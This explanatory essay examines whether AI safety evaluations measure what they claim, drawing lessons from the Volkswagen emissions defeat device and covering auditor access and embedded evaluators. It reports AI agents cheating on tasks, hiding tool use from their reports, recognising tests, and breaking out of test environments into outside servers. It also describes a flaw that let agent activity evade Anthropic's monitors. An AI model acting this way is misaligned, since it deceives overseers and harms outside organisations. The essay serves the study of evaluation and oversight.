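An evaluation is valid if its score measures the property it names. On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker with a score for reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's checks while defeating its purpose. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train models on them.

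OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also reports scores of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 (confidence interval 1.2% to 7.8%), 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The gap between 4% and 60% is far too large to be chance, so the tracker shows that some models cheat much more than others on these tasks. The order near the top is less certain. If the interval for Opus 5.5 is a 95% interval, its width corresponds to about 140 independent runs, which is too few to reveal rare behaviour. Such intervals also usually leave out errors in deciding which runs count as cheating. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of clean runs, a model that never cheated would score about 1%, higher than GPT-6.2 Astra.

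An average can also hide very different patterns. A model that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others has the same 4% average as a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. A company could avoid using the first model for one kind of task, but it would have to check everything the second model did.

The score is weak evidence of how often an agent will cheat in ordinary work, because Gray Swan chose the scenarios and an agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. A low score also doesn't mean that a model is safe in other ways. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions in the material they read, but they cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

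Cheating also makes it harder to measure what models can do, because an agent that finds the answer online appears to have solved the task. AISI therefore reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. When a configuration mistake made one of its tasks impossible, the agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. The same model might therefore cheat much more in an evaluation with many impossible tasks than in one with solvable tasks.

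### Why "deception" needs a definition

Detecting cheating or deception in AI systems differs from detecting a trace chemical because these behaviors have no fixed structure to check a result against. PFOS has the same structure in a Minnesota laboratory and a Swedish one, so if a chemist mistakes a bile acid for it, others can demonstrate the error. Someone has to define cheating and deception, and the definition affects how many cases are counted.

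AISI counts an action as cheating if it is a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, even without any intent to deceive. Gray Swan's examples, as Faisal describes them, also include reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. A reader might call that cheating or just carelessness.

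Rewording a prompt can make a behaviour disappear. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated another researcher's experiment, in which GPT-6 Astra was told that the test would measure its ability to play chess. In all 20 games it used Stockfish, a powerful chess program, and never disclosed this in its final report. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own thinking. The model played five new games without Stockfish and lost.

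Seeing none in five games is compatible with a true rate of up to 45%, but even that is far below 20 out of 20. Hoang's explanation is that the model had reasonably assumed that its ability included its tools. But the added definition may also have signaled to the model that someone cared about the rule, and a misunderstanding doesn't explain why the model left the chess program out of its reports.

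One solution is to score overreach and deception separately. The evaluation organisation METR does this in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR rates overreach by how far an agent knowingly went beyond its task, and deception by what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. It found elements of both in 25 of the cases. Hoang's first 20 games would be doubtful cases of overreach, because the prompt did not forbid the chess program. Their deception rating would depend on whether leaving something out of a report counts as concealing it.

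## When the thing being measured can recognise the test

Chemists measuring pollutants had to worry about contamination, losses and look-alike compounds, but not about a sample that behaved differently because they were measuring it. A CFC molecule captures an electron whether or not anyone is testing for it, and lead from a dirty bottle still shows up when a chemist runs a blank. A pollution source that contains a computer, however, can behave differently during a test. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test and weakened the pollution controls the rest of the time.

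### Measuring exhaust on the road

Regulators test cars on a chassis dynamometer, a fixture that holds the car in place while its wheels turn on rollers. The driver follows a published speed profile. The main American one lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.8 kilometres. A fixed profile makes results comparable, but it also means manufacturers know exactly what the car will do during the test.

Portable instruments grew out of an earlier dispute, in which the US government accused makers of heavy diesel engines of selling engines that were clean in the laboratory but dirty on the highway. Under settlements with six companies, West Virginia University built an on-board system that measured nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog, over 30-second windows. *Measurement of In-Use, On-Board Emissions from Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2001) describes the system.

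The study that exposed Volkswagen was meant to show European legislators that low diesel emissions were feasible, not to find cheating. European researchers had found diesel cars emitting 4 to 7 times the NOx limit on certain routes. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, looked for clean diesels in America because the limits there were stricter. It paid the West Virginia team about $69,000, according to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

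*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes the commercial instrument the team used. A probe in the exhaust pipe drew gas through a heated tube to analysers inside the car. A converter turned nitrogen dioxide into nitric oxide, and a detector measured the light nitric oxide gives off when it reacts with ozone. A flow meter recorded the volume of exhaust, and a satellite receiver recorded the distance driven. The equipment ran on a separate petrol generator, so it drew no current from the car.

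Those readings give the mass of NOx per kilometre. In an invented example, a car travelling at 1 kilometre a minute produces 1.5 cubic metres of exhaust a minute, or about 62 moles of gas, containing 200 parts per million of NOx. Regulators count NOx as nitrogen dioxide, at 46 grams a mole:

62 × 200 × 10^-6 × 46 = 0.57 grams per kilometre

That is 13 times the American limit of 0.043. To check the instrument, the team ran it alongside California's certification laboratory while a Volkswagen Passat followed the official profile. The laboratory measured 0.018 grams per kilometre and the portable instrument 0.015, so the instrument was not exaggerating. These are the averages for the three cars, in grams per kilometre:

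| | VW Jetta | VW Passat | BMW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official laboratory test | 0.022 | 0.016 | no data |
| Highway | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Los Angeles streets | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Hills | 1.51 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| San Diego streets | 1.48 | 0.68 | not tested |
| San Francisco streets | not tested | 0.82 | 0.05 |

In the hills the Jetta emitted 35 times the limit and nearly 70 times its own laboratory result. The engines were already warm when the road tests began, which should have made low emissions easier. The BMW stayed near the limit on most of the same roads, which showed that a diesel could do so. But it also emitted about ten times the limit in the hills, so a high reading alone doesn't prove cheating. Thompson and colleagues did not allege cheating. They suggested that the Passat might have too small a catalyst or inject less of the fluid that removes NOx. ICCT (2014) later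 combined their results with European data, covering 15 diesel cars and more than 140 hours of driving.

### How the software recognised the test

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues worked out the method from the engine computer's code and leaked technical documents. The software tracked the time since the car had first exceeded a certain speed and the distance it had covered. It compared both with upper and lower bounds for up to seven known test profiles. The car stayed in its clean mode until it had gone outside the bounds of every profile, then switched to the dirtier mode for the rest of the drive.

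A car cruising at 100 km/h covers nearly 17 kilometres in ten minutes. At the American test's average speed it would cover less than 6, so the distance covered soon distinguishes ordinary driving from a test. The West Virginia team's Los Angeles route included part of the 1970s drive that regulators had used to derive the official test profile. But traffic and traffic lights never reproduce the profile's distances at the same times, and the Passat still emitted 19 times the limit on that route.

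If Volkswagen's software misclassified a real drive as a test, the car ran clean for longer, which the company could at first tolerate. But according to a 2017 statement of facts that Volkswagen agreed with the US Department of Justice, its engineers suspected in 2012 that long periods in test mode were damaging exhaust systems. They changed the cars to start in road mode and added a check of the steering wheel, which nobody turns on a dynamometer. A supervisor approved that check in April 2013, while the West Virginia team was out testing.

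The road results did not reveal the software. Regulators questioned Volkswagen for more than a year after the report came out in May 2014, while the company's supervisors concealed the cause and appeared to cooperate. Engineers admitted the software existed on 3 September 2015. The EPA's checks on cars already in use had missed the problem because they also took place on a dynamometer.

### Tuning, leakage and recognition

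A gap between test results and ordinary behaviour can arise in AI models in three ways, and each needs a different check.

A developer can tune a model for the test by training it on similar material or by releasing whichever version scores best. This is closest to what Volkswagen did, although a developer may do it without meaning to deceive anyone. Keeping the test secret makes this tuning harder.

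Test questions can also leak into the training data, so the model has already seen the answers. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, *Issues in Science and Technology*, 2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed this for several standard tests in its report on GPT-4, and that analysts found similar contamination with Meta's Llama 2. An evaluator can expose leakage by writing new questions of equal difficulty and seeing whether the score drops.

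Finally, the model may infer from the prompt that it is being tested and respond differently, even if nobody intended it to. Keeping questions secret or writing new ones doesn't solve this problem, because the model can still recognise them as test questions.

### How often models recognise a test

Researchers usually measure test recognition by having a judge search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from AISI that show the weakness of this approach.

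| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mentioned being tested without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Recognition fell by about four-fifths by the first measure and more than tripled by the second. Asking the model has its own weakness, because the question may prompt a suspicion that did not affect its earlier answers. Interpreting the figures also requires a blank measurement of how often the same model calls a genuine conversation a test.

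Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied the internal activity of six models whose weights are public. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether they announced a real user or an AI evaluator, and calculated the average difference in activity between the two versions. They then used that difference to score prompts from real conversations and from a published test of honesty as more or less test-like.

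In every model, at the best layer (stage of processing), a randomly chosen test prompt had a better than 70% chance of scoring as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet when the researchers collected 3,000 answers to the honesty test from each model, a judge found no sign of test recognition in at least 93.9% of them. The internal score also barely predicted which answers showed any.

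This is good evidence that the models' internal activity differs between the two kinds of prompt, but weaker evidence that they recognise tests. Published test questions differ from ordinary chats in style and subject, and the score may partly reflect that. But when the researchers artificially pushed the activity in the test-like direction, models talked more about being tested, so the direction is related to the idea of being tested.

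### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Donnelly and colleagues review experiments with mixed results. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed the rate of covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' internal activity, which also changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that adding or removing remarks about testing had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

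These experiments are more informative than a correlation, because a model that often mentions tests may also behave better for unrelated reasons. The experiments do not provide a single correction that evaluators could apply to every model.

If a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary runs but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises a random share r of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 2% × (1 − r).

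| Share of tests recognised | Measured rate of misbehaviour |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 2% |
| 45.5% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 0.02% |

Recognition at the rate measured for Opus 4.6 would hide less than half of the misbehaviour. At a recognition rate of 99%, evaluators would need 100 times as many runs to see the same number of cases than if the model recognised none of the tests. At any rate, the error could be larger if the tests a model recognises are the ones most likely to provoke misbehaviour.

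Evaluators already treat this as a practical obstacle. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model because the model's outputs referred to the test too often for the results to be reliable.

### The measurement trap

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that recognition is part of a broader problem. They write that AI measurements are "not external to the objects being measured", because the same competition and incentives shape both the models and the tests. They build on the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that people who know how they will be assessed start working towards the measure instead of its purpose. In their view, AI makes this worse because a model can adapt to a test without any engineer deciding that it should.

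Gasser and colleagues propose three principles. Overseers should regularly ask whether a test still measures what it was meant to measure. They should keep several separate measures, because a combined score can hide that a model has become more capable but less safe. They should also study why tests fail, watching for scores that suddenly reach the maximum or rise without any improvement in real use. To put these principles into practice, Gasser and colleagues want evaluators with different incentives, periodic independent reviews, and a sunset clause for every major test, so that it lapses unless someone shows it still works.

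The argument is stronger on incentives than on mechanism. It includes the claim that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is under way, but a model's weights normally stay fixed during a test. The adaptation happens in later training, which a developer controls and an auditor could in principle examine. The Volkswagen case also suggests that a measure can remain useful after a manufacturer has learned to beat one test. The limit in grams per kilometre was still meaningful and the laboratory's analysers were accurate, but regulators needed to measure the same quantity under conditions that the software did not recognise.

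Sunset clauses would also have a drawback, because a test that keeps changing can't show a trend. Scientists detected the unreported CFC-11 emissions only because their calibration had stayed steady for years. Running the old and new tests together temporarily would preserve some of the comparison. Carder and colleagues suggested something similar for cars, with "surprise" or periodically refreshed driving profiles.

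### Realistic tests, real use and internal measurements

The most direct response is to make tests more realistic. An evaluator can check realism by mixing test prompts with genuine ones and seeing whether a classifier or the model itself can tell them apart. Work by Donnelly and colleagues suggests that some tests are very easy to pick out. They trained a reference model, based on Qwen3.5-27B, to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test and to avoid mentioning tests in its reasoning. The model marked 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 14.8% of its answers in real conversations.

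On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the figure was only 5%, but the model may have recognised more of the requests as tests without using the symbol. In one set of tests for agents, the symbol appeared in 0.4% of answers even when the instructions stated that the interaction was an evaluation, perhaps because the model had not learned to use the symbol there.

Evaluators who sample real use don't need a convincing imitation of it, just as emissions testers who drove on real roads didn't. But they need permission to see those interactions, and the data are messier. On the West Virginia team's drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, cold and rain limited gas measurements to about 60% of the route. The Jetta's highway emissions doubled between two runs, one of them in rush hour while the car was also cleaning its soot filter. Real use of an AI model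 varies at least as much, and the rare situation an evaluator is worried about may not appear until harm has been done. Gasser and colleagues cite a US government report from March 2026 that found monitoring after release far less developed than testing before it.

Internal measurements could in principle show whether an AI model has recognised a particular test. With cars, inspecting the engine software worked well once investigators knew what to look for. Contag and colleagues searched 926 versions and found potential defeat devices in 406. The code contained a variable that was 1 in test mode and 0 on the road, although its name described an "acoustic condition".

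Nobody writes such a variable into a language model, so researchers have to infer it from patterns of activity. Donnelly and colleagues used their § symbol to check three families of methods for doing this. None could reliably predict from the reference model's activity before the symbol whether it would appear, even though the model was mostly responding to obvious cues such as exam-style questions. For now, a negative result from these methods can't show that a model mistook a test for real use.

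## Who can get access to inspect an AI system

Lovelock and Patterson did not need permission from DuPont or the oil companies to collect air in Ireland or seawater, respectively. Hansen's team bought human serum from supply companies that would have sold it to other laboratories too. 3M could keep its identification of PFOS secret, but it couldn't stop others from taking samples. Most leading AI models, by contrast, run only on computers that their developers control. Outsiders can send a model questions, but the developer sets the terms, can read the questions, and can change the model or close their accounts.

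### What each level of access can answer

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for deeper access. It describes grey-box access, a level between black-box and white-box that reveals some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Full white-box access also lets the inspector train the model further. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built, tested and uses the model.

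In practice, these categories divide into smaller steps:

| What the inspector can use | A question it helps to answer |
| --- | --- |
| Public interface | How does the product, with its safety filters on, respond to this request? |
| Fuller black-box access (filters off, raw reasoning visible) | What can the model do when nothing blocks it? |
| White-box access | Does a hidden ability appear after a little more training? |
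| Training data | Had the model already seen the test questions? |
| Usage records | How often does a behaviour occur in real use? |
| Unreleased models and internal systems | What do models do inside the company, and do its monitors notice? |

An inspector using a public interface tests the model and its filters together, so they can't tell whether the model or a filter produced a refusal. Developers also limit how many requests a user can send. If the limit were 1,000 a day, the 30,000 runs needed to look for a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs would take a month.

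Grey-box access can make that search much shorter. Suppose a model has deleted a file and, when asked whether it did, has a 1-in-10,000 chance of lying with the single word "No". An inspector who sees only the outputs would again need about 30,000 runs. One who can also see the probability of each word can read off 0.0001 after a single run. For a longer answer, the inspector multiplies the probabilities of the words, so three words at 0.02, 0.5 and 0.9 give 0.009. But this works only for wordings the inspector has thought of, and the probabilities may change if the model writes out different reasoning first.

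White-box access also provides gradients, which show how a small change in each number inside the model would alter its output. A program can use them to search for a prompt that makes the model misbehave, instead of relying on trial and error. White-box access also allows further training, which can reveal abilities the model normally refuses to use. This matters if a thief might copy the weights.

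*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that inspectors need at least black-box access, which shows how the actual system behaves, works for any kind of model and exposes fewer secrets. Sheshadri and colleagues' results partly support this view, since changing the prompts helped their investigator more than reading the model's internal activity did. But their best techniques included prefilling and user-turn sampling, which public chat products generally don't allow. Even an inspector who doesn't need access to the model's internals may therefore need the developer's cooperation.

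Evaluators also need enough time with a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that AISI and the evaluation company Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. They propose three levels of access, each setting how deeply evaluators can access the model, what information they receive and how much time they have. The lowest level might suit a minor update, and the highest a model with a large jump in ability.

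### Why developers limit access

Developers worry most about security. If an outside evaluator works over the internet, someone could steal the login details and use them to copy the model's weights or remove safety controls. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that inspectors can instead work in the developer's offices on the developer's machines, as bank inspectors do. Casper and colleagues suggest letting inspectors run any analysis they like on a model without being able to copy its weights.

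Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an inspector can't forget them. Even the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its size and design. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, and AI inspectors could accept a similar wait before joining competitors. Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out that such inspectors might leak less than the developer's own staff, who may be free to move straight to a rival. This is a good argument, although the wait would make inspectors harder to recruit.

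A malicious evaluator could also use a model without its refusals to plan a cyberattack. Vetting evaluators and logging what they do would reduce this risk. Developers also fear embarrassment and lawsuits. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could order a developer to hand over an inspection report too. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that developers largely have to accept this risk, because an inspection that could never find anything embarrassing would provide no assurance. They concede that as long as inspections are voluntary, companies that agree to them bear risks that others avoid.

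### Open weights and shared computers

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can study these models without an invitation. According to Casper and colleagues, most academic evaluation has historically used openly available models. A researcher who downloads the weights has a copy that the developer can't alter or take back, so another group can repeat the work years later. Similarly, Jensen could look for PCBs in old eagle feathers because a museum had kept them.

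However, published weights don't necessarily come with the training data, and they don't show how people use the model. Results from an open model also may not apply to a closed one, as the mixed findings on test recognition suggest.

Large open models also need expensive computers. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and at two bytes each they take up

405 × 10^9 × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes

A laboratory would need at least 11 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load a model that takes up a little over 800 gigabytes. Shared research computers can spread the cost. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US project led by Northeastern University, runs large open models and lets researchers elsewhere read and change their internal activity. A service like this solves the cost problem, but it can host a closed model only if the developer agrees.

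### Legal protection for testers

Looking for dangerous behaviour often means trying to get around a model's safeguards, which a developer's terms of use may forbid. A tester then risks losing their account or being sued. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends "safe harbors", rules that protect research done in good faith. The protection would depend on following established good practice, so that people harmed by a test still have someone to hold responsible.

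That condition is reasonable because tests can harm outsiders. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which models undergoing cybersecurity tests reached the internet through badly configured test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. An independent tester could make the same mistake. A safe harbor would let more people test public products, but it would not give them access to the weights, training data or unreleased models.

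### Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator can't normally read. The developer loads the encrypted weights into it, and the inspector loads a test. The enclave runs a program that both sides have approved, releases only the agreed results, and issues a signed record of which program it ran. This keeps the weights hidden from the inspector and prevents the developer from seeing the test questions and tuning the model to them.

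A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. A developer could publish a digital fingerprint of a model's weights, then prove that a model with that fingerprint produced a particular test score. If it also proved that the model answering customers had the same fingerprint, outsiders would know that the developer had not submitted a specially prepared model for testing.

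Neither method is ready for routine use on the largest models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once, and that the tools probably need to handle large calculations more efficiently. Both methods guarantee only that the computer ran the agreed test on the agreed model, so the proof would still be valid if the model recognised the test and behaved unusually well.

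Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. An auditor at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible and place the best current practice at the lowest level.

### Evaluators invited by developers

An invited evaluator can see much more than an outsider, but the developer decides how much. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

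In March 2026 one METR employee also spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found that changing one setting could make the system misclassify an agent's activity, making the monitors much less likely to check it. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, METR considered this flaw very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

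In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. OpenAI invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They worked on site for six days but could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

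That September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic started with METR in October. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR sent six people and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety information because some is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It wants evaluators to examine that material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

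The first results showed how much a company can withhold even without a veto. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence removed, which is much better than silence. But readers have to trust METR's judgement more than Patterson's readers had to trust his, because he could publish how much lead each step of his analysis added.

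### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said that they broke clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

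Korbak says that OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked, and when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been discussing with people outside OpenAI how to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. He says that senior staff knew about this and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

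In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three OpenAI oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information to the press. They also write that internal policies "were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the three researchers have an obvious interest in how people see their conduct. The two accounts may not fully contradict each other, since Korbak could have broken an information rule while doing his job, especially if the rules were still changing. Either way, employees who help outside investigators need to know in advance what they may share. Otherwise their safest course is to share very little, which makes the inspection less effective.

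The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify reducing METR's access. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice if the models did.

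The terms of Transluce's pilot with OpenAI fall short of the promise made in September. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's six weeks of access are not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any request for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, although the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee will receive the full report.

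NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

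Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition, under which Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but considers it a retreat from the original promise.

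### What the law requires

Illinois has gone furthest among American states. Its law SB 315 requires large developers of the most advanced models to choose and pay an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements. The first audits are due in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

California's SB 53 has no such audit requirement. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

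In the European Union, developers that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to give qualified independent evaluators "appropriate" access to test their models. The code doesn't define "appropriate" in practical terms, so Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues tried to. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself and fine companies, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

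These rules give governments information or powers, and they create work for auditors whom developers hire. None of the provisions described here gives a university researcher the right to inspect a closed model. A researcher in Guy's position today could read the company's safety framework but could not demand access to the model.

### What an independent inspection would cost

Inspections have no standard price, so any budget depends on assumptions. The budget below starts from Apollo's team of six for four months, or 24 person-months. Two engineers to build reference models and one person to handle legal and security work would bring the total to 36 person-months.

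The team runs the model 30,000 times for each of ten behaviours, to catch any that occur as rarely as once in 10,000 runs. It also needs about 38,000 clean transcripts to measure its judge's false-positive rate. The unit prices are invented round numbers.

| Item | Quantity | Price each | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | 36 person-months | $30,000 | $1,080,000 |
| Test runs | 300,000 | $1 | $300,000 |
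| Clean transcripts | 38,000 | $1 | $38,000 |
| Judging the transcripts | 338,000 | $0.20 | $67,600 |
| Reference models | 40 | $10,000 | $400,000 |
| Vetting, security, insurance and legal advice | | | $200,000 |
| Total | | | $2,085,600 |

The total is about 30 times what ICCT paid for the road tests that exposed Volkswagen. It depends heavily on task length. If the agent worked for hours, so that each run cost $10 instead of $1, the total would rise to about $5.1 million.

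Half of the 40 reference models would have a planted behaviour and half would not, and the inspectors would not know which were which. Even if they found all 20 planted behaviours, their true miss rate m could still be fairly high:

(1 − m)^20 = 0.05, so m = 14%

The same calculation applies to false alarms on the 20 clean models. To bring either figure below 5%, the team would need to test about 60 models of that kind without a mistake. The team should build these models from the one under inspection, which requires permission to train copies of it on the developer's machines.

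Money is probably not the main obstacle for the richest companies. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in their capacity for this work (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, enough for about 95 inspections at $2.1 million each. But 95 inspections would need about 285 full-time staff, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that few organisations are qualified to do the work.

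Who pays for an inspection affects how far others can trust its results. The lead industry paid for most of Kehoe's research, and an auditor who depends on one developer for income has a similar conflict of interest. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic acknowledges that independent evaluation has no settled funding system. One option is to charge every large developer a fee and let a separate body choose the inspectors. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and they want urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

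The inspectors would need the released model with and without its filters, at least one unreleased version, and white-box access on the developer's machines. They would also need to search the training data and see a sample of usage records with personal details removed. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose that the developer grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it would share with the inspectors. A written rule should also set out what employees may discuss and protect those who follow it.

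The inspectors should control the text of their report, and the contract should give the developer a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to request redactions. Charnock, Williams and colleagues would allow redactions only for sensitive information, not for unfavourable findings, and would have inspectors state whether a redaction affects their conclusions. The developer's board and a government body should receive the unredacted report. The government body could then check whether the company had removed trade secrets or unwelcome results.
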